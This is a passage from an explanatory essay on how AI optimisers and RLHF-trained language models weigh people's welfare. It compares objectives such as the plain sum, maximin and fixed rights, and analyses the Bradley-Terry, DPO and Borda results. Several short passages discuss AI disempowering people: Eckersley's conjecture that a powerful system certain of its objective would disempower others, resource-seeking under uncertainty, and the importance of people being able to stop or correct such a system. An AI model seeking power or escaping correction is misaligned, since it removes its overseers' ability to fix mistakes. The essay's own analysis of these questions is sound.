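One reply is that a well-designed system would ask people what they want and help them achieve it. Sparrow accepts that AI could be a useful tool in this way. But consulting people does not make them free if the system can ignore their answers. Another is that engineers could make the system incapable of ever wanting to harm anyone. Sparrow doubts that this is feasible, or that a system with such limits would count as a genuine agent. It would also be dangerous if the system was permanently committed to a mistaken view of people's interests. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect,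 we should reconsider whether to do research on AI at all.

This argument, like the objection to Ann owning a contented Bob, will not persuade a hedonist if everyone enjoys life under the system. Sparrow's conclusion may be too strong even for those who agree with him about freedom, because some people might reasonably give up some independence to cure terrible diseases. He allows that there might be cases in which people should accept the bargain.

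Utilitarians have their own reason to keep the power to correct such a system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy depends on people being able to stop the robot or change its objective. If the objective contains an error, losing that power could permanently lower total welfare. This argument for human control would weaken as people became more confident in the objective, but Sparrow's would not.

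### Objectives that allow for doubt

A designer who wants to include equality must decide how much weight to give it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that even an AI concerned with human well-being would have to adopt some level of inequality aversion, which would certainly differ from the level some people want. Eckersley goes further in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, arguing that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use an objective that ranks every outcome with certainty.

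He starts from theorems in population ethics showing that no ranking can satisfy certain principles all at once, though each seems plausible. Huemer's three worlds have the same structure, since no consistent ranking can place A+ above A, A above B, and B above A+.

Eckersley considers two ways for an optimiser to represent doubt. One is to treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. At least two of the three comparisons among A, A+ and B have to stay open, because if only one were open, the other two would settle it. For instance, if A+ is better than A and A is better than B, then A+ must be better than B.

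The other way is to assign each comparison a probability. Every possible ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 100%. At least one judgement therefore has at least a one in three chance of being violated. For a cycle of n + 1 comparisons, that chance is at least 1/(n + 1). When the system is unsure, it could ask people for guidance or choose at random among options likely enough to be best.

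Eckersley conjectures that a powerful system that is certain of its open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, because they might interfere with its plans. He expects a system that is uncertain about its objective to leave others alone unless they threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture. The second is doubtful because a system unsure what to value may still seek resources that would be useful whatever it eventually decides.

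The theorems are also a weaker objection to the sum when the population is fixed. The plain sum then ranks every pair of societies without contradiction, even if some of its verdicts are unattractive. Doubt about those verdicts is a reason for caution, but it comes from ethical disagreement, not logical impossibility. If the designer averages the scores from several theories, she creates another fixed objective that the optimiser can pursue without any uncertainty.

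### Six designs on the same cases

*When to Ask a Question* (2026) expresses aversion to inequality as a single number, from zero for the plain sum to infinity for maximin. The square-root rule corresponds to one half. A floor, a set of rights or a procedure for handling doubt changes the objective in other ways. Here are six designs:

- **Plain sum:** maximise total welfare.
- **Concave sum:** maximise the sum of the square roots of welfare.
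- **Floor:** maximise the total after bringing everyone up to 30 if possible.
- **Maximin:** maximise the lowest welfare.
- **Fixed rights:** maximise the total, but never put anyone under another's unaccountable command.
- **Doubt:** put 40% confidence in the plain sum and 30% each in the concave sum and maximin. Act only if theories with at least 80% of the confidence agree, and otherwise ask people.

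The test cases are:

1. Everyone can have 45, or half can have 80 and half 20.
2. The optimiser divides 1,000 units of resources among 1,000 people. Each unit gives anyone 50 units of welfare, but the optimiser misjudges people's capacities as before.
3. A digital mind joins the same 1,000 people and gets 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources. The optimiser now knows everyone's capacity.
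4. One person has incurable pain and a welfare of 5, while 999 others have 80. A treatment would raise her to 6 and lower everyone else to 40.
5. A thousand people can live as equals at 50, or 100 can command the rest, with the commanders at 90 and the others at 52.

| Design | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 80 and 20 | Everything to one person | Everything to the digital mind | No treatment | Commanders |
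| Concave sum | Tie | Shares from about 0.68 to 1.32 | Half to the digital mind | No treatment | Commanders |
| Floor | 45 each | About 0.6 each, the rest to one person | 0.6 to each person, the rest to the digital mind | Depends on the wording | Commanders |
| Maximin | 45 each | Shares from about 0.75 to 1.46 | Almost everything to the people | Treatment | Commanders |
| Fixed rights | 80 and 20 | Everything to one person | Everything to the digital mind | No treatment | Equals |
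| Doubt | Ask people | Ask people | Ask people | Ask people | Commanders |

The concave sum limits the damage from measurement errors, but it offers little protection against copying. In case 3, the digital mind gets half the resources and each person's welfare falls from 50 to 25. With 1,000 such minds, the people would share only 0.1% of the resources and each have a welfare of about 0.05.

Maximin is much less vulnerable to copies, because each copy needs only a tiny amount of resources to match a person's welfare. It also keeps shares fairly equal in case 2, although it gives the smallest share to the person whose capacity the optimiser overestimates most. But in case 4, maximin gives one person a single unit of welfare by taking nearly 40,000 units from other people.

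A floor protects people from losing everything while letting the optimiser use the remaining resources to maximise total welfare. In case 3 the floor uses 60% of the resources, so a utilitarian would give up a great deal of welfare to provide it. If wealth grew ten thousandfold, the same floor would use only 0.006%, which is why Shulman and Bostrom's compromise requires little sacrifice in a rich enough world. Measurement errors still affect the floor. If the optimiser overestimated someone's capacity by 10%, that person's true welfare would be about 27, not 30.

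The wording of the floor also matters. If the optimiser must first reduce every shortfall as much as it can, it will impose the treatment in case 4. If it only counts how many people are below 30, it will ignore the person in pain because she cannot reach that level. A designer could avoid both extremes by limiting how much other people must give up to help someone below the floor.

Fixed rights are the only design in the table that prevents the hierarchy in case 5. As defined here, they do not guarantee anyone an income, although a designer could add a right to subsistence. A fixed list may also omit an important right or leave out digital minds. If the optimiser could suspend the rights whenever it liked, everyone would still depend on its goodwill, and Sparrow's objection would apply.

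Doubt prevents rash decisions in the first four cases, but only if people can answer sensibly and the system follows their answer. It provides no protection in case 5, because all three theories are based only on welfare levels and imply that the hierarchy is better. The system therefore imposes the hierarchy without asking anyone.

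## How AI models trained on human judgements weigh people against each other

The optimisers in those test cases had explicit objectives. Developers instead train current language models on people's judgements of particular answers, without a social welfare function that fixes how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. They weigh people against each other through decisions that look technical, such as whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the replies.

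The usual way to train AI models on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the method appeals because people can recognise a good answer much more easily than they can write down what makes it good.

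### From comparisons to a score

In outline, RLHF has four steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. An annotator picks the better one.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score, so that the scores predict the annotators' picks.
4. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

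Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The chance that someone picks answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)).

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that A is picked is 50%. It is 73% if A leads by 1, 95% if A leads by 3 and 99.995% if A leads by 10. Fitting the model reverses this calculation, so if 73% of the picks went to A, A's score should be 1 higher than B's.

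This works well if annotators want the same thing and disagree only by mistake. If they want different things, one score per answer has to settle their disagreement. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices together. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but has the same effect in the paper's analysis.

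### A mild majority and an intense minority

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by 3 units of welfare, 40% prefer answer B by 10, and each person's picks follow the Bradley-Terry model. People in the majority pick A about 95% of the time, and people in the minority almost never do. A's share of all the picks is

0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.57.

A leads B by 57 to 43 in the pooled data, so the reward model gives A the higher score. But among 100 people, the 60 in the majority would gain 3 units each from A, or 180 in total, while the 40 in the minority would gain 10 units each from B, or 400 in total. Total welfare is therefore 220 units higher under B.

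The minority's stronger feelings have little effect because no one can pick B more than 100% of the time. Someone who prefers B by 3 units already picks it 95% of the time, so someone who prefers it by 10 units can pick it at most 5 percentage points more often. Pooling gives every pick equal weight, however much welfare is at stake. It doesn't give people equal weight, since an annotator who judges a thousand pairs has a thousand times the influence of one who judges a single pair.

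Training can then magnify a small lead. A's fitted score is only 0.29 higher than B's. If the language model was equally likely to give either answer before training, and the penalty is weak enough to multiply this lead by ten, the model will end up giving A about 95% of the time.

Pooling does better when preferences are weak. If the majority preferred A by 0.3 units and the minority preferred B by 1, B would win about 55% of the picks, which agrees with the sum. The Bradley-Terry curve is almost straight for small differences, so a preference three times as strong shifts someone's picks about three times as far, but the curve flattens for large differences. RLHF can therefore come close to utilitarianism on questions where people are nearly indifferent, and go wrong where some of them care a lot.

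Even that assumes that people who choose more consistently care more. A careful annotator with a mild preference may choose more consistently than a hurried one with a strong preference, and the fitted numbers would then overstate how much the careful annotator cares. Harsanyi's theorem has the same problem, because choices alone do not make one person's unit of utility comparable with another's.

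Comparisons also omit how well off people are to begin with. Here are two situations in which the majority prefers A by 3 and the minority prefers B by 10:

| | Majority's welfare with A | Majority's welfare with B | Minority's welfare with A | Minority's welfare with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority worse off | 80 | 77 | 20 | 30 |
| Minority better off | 23 | 20 | 80 | 90 |

Maximin and Nash welfare favour B when the minority is worse off and A when it is better off. The annotators make the same picks in both situations, so the reward model favours A each time, even though A has a lower total and a wider gap in welfare when the minority is worse off. RLHF is therefore not necessarily utilitarian, and any egalitarian result it produces is a coincidence.

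Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average utility such methods can lose. They define distortion as the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility the trained model achieves. Let β (beta) be the largest difference anyone can feel between two answers, in the units used here. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 in some cases.

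In an example close to the limit, 5% of people strongly prefer B, by 10 units, and 95% slightly prefer A, by 0.11 units. Their pooled picks favour A by 50.1 to 49.9, although B would do almost five times as much good.

RLHF's distortion can exceed this limit, reaching about β even without the penalty for changing the model's behaviour. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit if the developer samples the pairs of answers in certain ways. These are worst cases, so they don't measure the welfare loss from a typical chatbot.

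Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee of about β/2. It does not use the scores, and instead trains a model whose answers do as well as possible in comparisons with those of any rival model. It does not help the intense minority in the original example, because A still wins most of the comparisons. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to Nash welfare.

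### More than two answers

When there are several possible answers, RLHF behaves like an old voting rule, the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers in exactly this order. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO follows it too. They give an example with three equally common types of reader:

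| Summary | Reader who likes long ones | Reader who likes short ones | Reader who mildly likes medium ones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but DPO favours it because it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. It is also the most equal outcome and the one maximin would choose. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency to reward broad acceptability over strong support. But the tendency doesn't protect a minority who all strongly dislike an answer that most people slightly prefer.

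The result can also depend on alternatives that nobody would choose. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second answer is best. DPO favours the second answer if the third makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison. At 4%, it favours the first, because the first does better than the second against the third. Nobody's welfare has changed, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

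Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible replies as competing answers and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each one. The Borda count ranked a reply first that was only the second or third choice of each group, while averaging the estimated values favoured "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each reply appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner. The estimates again rely on people's choices as a measure of how strongly they feel.

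Many developers discard still more information by recording only which answer most annotators preferred in each pair. A majority of 51% then has the same effect as a majority of 99%. In the example of the mild majority, the training data would omit the 43% of picks that went to B.

A reward model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen because a real reward model can't score every answer independently. It has to work out the scores of new answers from features they share with old ones, and the features that matter in most of the other comparisons can push the scores in the wrong direction. This failure makes everyone worse off, and it doesn't arise from conflicts between people.

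### What one comparison per person leaves out

Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare and maximin rank the first answer higher. Half of people prefer the first answer and half prefer the second, so their pooled choices split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent or if the values of the two answers were swapped.

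To see what a second question adds, suppose an ordinary answer is worth 2 units to everyone, and a developer could make it warmer or briefer. In one population, a warmer answer is worth one unit more to half the people and one unit less to the other half, and nobody cares about brevity. In another, brevity divides people in the same way and nobody cares about warmth. A developer who dislikes inequality should avoid changing warmth in the first population and brevity in the second.

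If each person makes only one comparison, the two populations look the same, because every comparison that anyone cares about splits each one evenly. But the developer could ask each person both whether they would like the answer to be warmer and briefer and whether they would like it to be warmer and longer.

| Person | Warmer and briefer? | Warmer and longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Likes warmth | Yes | Yes |
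| Dislikes warmth | No | No |
| Likes brevity | Yes | No |
| Dislikes brevity | No | Yes |

Half the replies to each question are still "yes" in both populations. But each person gives the same reply twice if warmth divides people, and two different replies if brevity does. The developer can tell the two populations apart only by recording which replies came from the same person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that typical datasets don't keep that information.

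Ge and colleagues prove more generally that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the largest total welfare, but not to find out how widely welfare varies between people. A developer can learn the whole distribution of preferences from two comparisons per person, or from one if people also state whether their preference is strong. The developer could then pursue Nash welfare, or subtract a penalty for inequality from average welfare.

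Ge and colleagues' claim about the largest total only seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues' proof that one comparison per person is not enough, because the two papers make different assumptions. Ge and colleagues represent each person's preferences as an arrow, with one coordinate for each feature of an answer, and give all the arrows the same length. This means people can care about different features, but everyone cares equally overall. They also assume the developer can ask about any combination of features. If she picks combinations at random, the average direction of the answers people choose matches the average direction of their arrows.

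In this framework, the minority that cares intensely about B must care less about other features, and asking about those features would reveal this. That is useful if true. But giving all the arrows the same length is another convention for comparing people's units, much like setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. It also cannot represent someone who has more at stake overall.

Other kinds of questions could help too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses research that recommends three-way feedback when groups have systematically different preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that an even split on a two-way question may mean that people really differ, or that many have no preference and the question forced them to choose. Developers could also record how long annotators take to answer, since response times give some information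 about how strongly people feel.

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can partly correct DPO's bias if each comparison comes with a second one by the same annotator. If every type of user judges every pair of answers, she can find the policy with the highest average reward, but only by discarding the pairs on which the types disagree. They prove that no direct method like DPO can avoid discarding this data. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computation and storage.

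A finished model can also ask users what they want. In the simplified setting of *When to Ask a Question*, a user has one of two possible preferences about each of several details, and the model guesses the preferences it doesn't ask about. Each question is as bad for the user as one wrong guess. Suppose there are ten details and 80% of users are typical. A typical user has a 90% chance of wanting the usual choice for each detail, and an atypical user has a 90% chance of wanting the opposite choice.

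| | Typical user's utility | Atypical user's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9 | 1 | 7.40 |
| One question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

The total is 0.02 per person higher if the model asks no questions. A developer with even a slight aversion to inequality would still have it ask one, because the reply usually shows which kind of user it is dealing with. The model can then give different people different answers, which makes the outcome nearly equal while barely lowering the total.

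### Training that favours the worse off

Some researchers have built aversion to inequality into training. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group does worst. This should stop a majority from outvoting a minority.

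Maximin depends on which group does worst, but comparisons reveal differences between answers, not levels of welfare, so the developer has to choose a zero for each group's scores. Suppose the majority prefers A by 3 and the minority prefers B by 10. If B is worth zero to both groups, then A is worth 3 to the majority and −10 to the minority, and maximin chooses B. If A is worth zero to both instead, the same preferences make B worth −3 to the majority and 10 to the minority, and maximin chooses A.

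Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum ranks answers in the same order whatever zero point the developer chooses for each person's rewards. They conclude that maximin and Nash welfare are unsuitable for combining rewards learned from comparisons. Comparisons alone don't show who is badly off, but a developer who knew this from other evidence could still use either rule. The result therefore doesn't show that distribution is unimportant.

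Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, supply a zero by comparing each person's outcome with what a coin toss between the two options would give them. They assume that the developer has already estimated each person's preferences separately. She can then maximise the sum while limiting how far anyone may fall below the coin toss. With A and B again, the possibilities include:

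| Rule | How often the model gives B | Gain for each person in the majority | Gain for each person in the minority | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 100% | −1.5 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Largest sum, with no loss above 0.6 | 70% | −0.6 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tightening the limit gradually moves the outcome from the largest sum towards maximin. With only one decision, maximin gives up all possible gains because every departure from a coin toss hurts someone. It would do better over many decisions, since people who lose on one question can win on others. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate their rules with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

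When the strength of people's preferences counts, they have a reason to exaggerate it. The majority could claim to prefer A by 30 units instead of 3. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain by misreporting if one person is picked at random and her preferences are followed. But this rule ignores how much people care, so it can't protect those who care most. It chooses A 60% of the time, which makes the average result 0.22 units worse than a coin toss.

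Rules that favour the worst off also depend heavily on accurate information about individuals. Suppose 1,000 people all have a welfare of 80, but an error records one of them at 5. The average falls by less than 0.1%, while the minimum falls from 80 to 5. Nash welfare is less sensitive to this error than maximin, since the geometric mean (the Nash product converted to a level per person) falls by only 0.3%, but recording that person at zero would reduce it to zero. Grouping annotators makes such errors less serious, but it also hides badly off people in groups that do well on average.

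Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply inequality aversion at an earlier stage, when the developer decides whose opinions to collect. Human judgements are expensive, so developers sometimes have an AI model predict what a person with a given profile would choose. The predictions are better for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues give each person a score U for how accurately the training data represent them, and spend a limited budget of human judgements to maximise

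w₁h(U₁ + ε) + w₂h(U₂ + ε) + … + wₙh(Uₙ + ε),

where h(u) = u^ρ/ρ, or the logarithm of u when ρ is 0. The weights w can favour a group that matters especially to the application, and ε (epsilon) is a small constant. The parameter ρ sets the aversion to inequality. At 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and as ρ falls far below zero it approaches maximin.

The tests set ρ to −5 and ε to 0.5, so the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with a score of 0.7 as for someone with a score of 0.9. These settings also gave double weight to a designated tenth of the population. Collecting human judgements for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in average predictive accuracy between training only on AI predictions and training only on people's actual preferences. The training tests used synthetic preferences and a small language model, with about four billion parameters,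 so larger tests with real people could turn out differently.

U does not measure welfare, so a rich person whose unusual tastes are hard to predict would get priority over a poor person with ordinary ones. More accurate data about minorities would help a developer who wanted to weigh everyone's interests fairly, but she would still have to decide how to weigh them.

The word "welfare" can mislead even more in other training methods. *GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to maximise the geometric mean of two scores, as in Nash welfare. One score is the user's and the other is the model's own, awarded for good answers, low running costs and correctly formatted reasoning. The method balances a user against an AI system and has no rule for how to treat two users with conflicting interests.

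### How a trained model values different people

Training can also produce unequal weights that no developer chose. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitting a utility to each outcome. They then calculated how many lives in one country the models would trade for a life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, they estimated that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

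If GPT-4o allocated medical care according to these figures, it would violate equal weight, and the total it maximised would not be total welfare. But the figures come from hypothetical questions that forced a choice. A model that values two lives equally, but always breaks the tie in favour of Japan, would appear to have a strong preference. Choices between unequal numbers of people are a better test, because a tie-breaking habit should not matter when one option saves more lives. An exchange rate estimated for one model is also poor evidence about later models, which developers train on different data.

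Developers try to shape such choices with written principles as well as comparisons. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists equal and fair treatment of individuals among many values, and gives no formula for weighing them. But it forbids Claude from ever helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, whatever the supposed benefits. This rule resembles the fixed-rights design, which rules out certain relations of command however much welfare they might produce, but the rule covers only extreme cases.

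In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to be impartial between people where neutrality is expected and to apply the same standards to similar cases. It also ruled out uses that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. This impartiality is compatible with maximizing total welfare, with maximin, which puts the worst-off first, and with every position between the two. A model could therefore follow the rule and still need some other basis for deciding whether ten units of benefit to a rich person outweigh nine to a poor one.

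Written principles therefore leave much of the weighing to training. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution is made by combining different people's views, and that someone must use discretion when its principles conflict.
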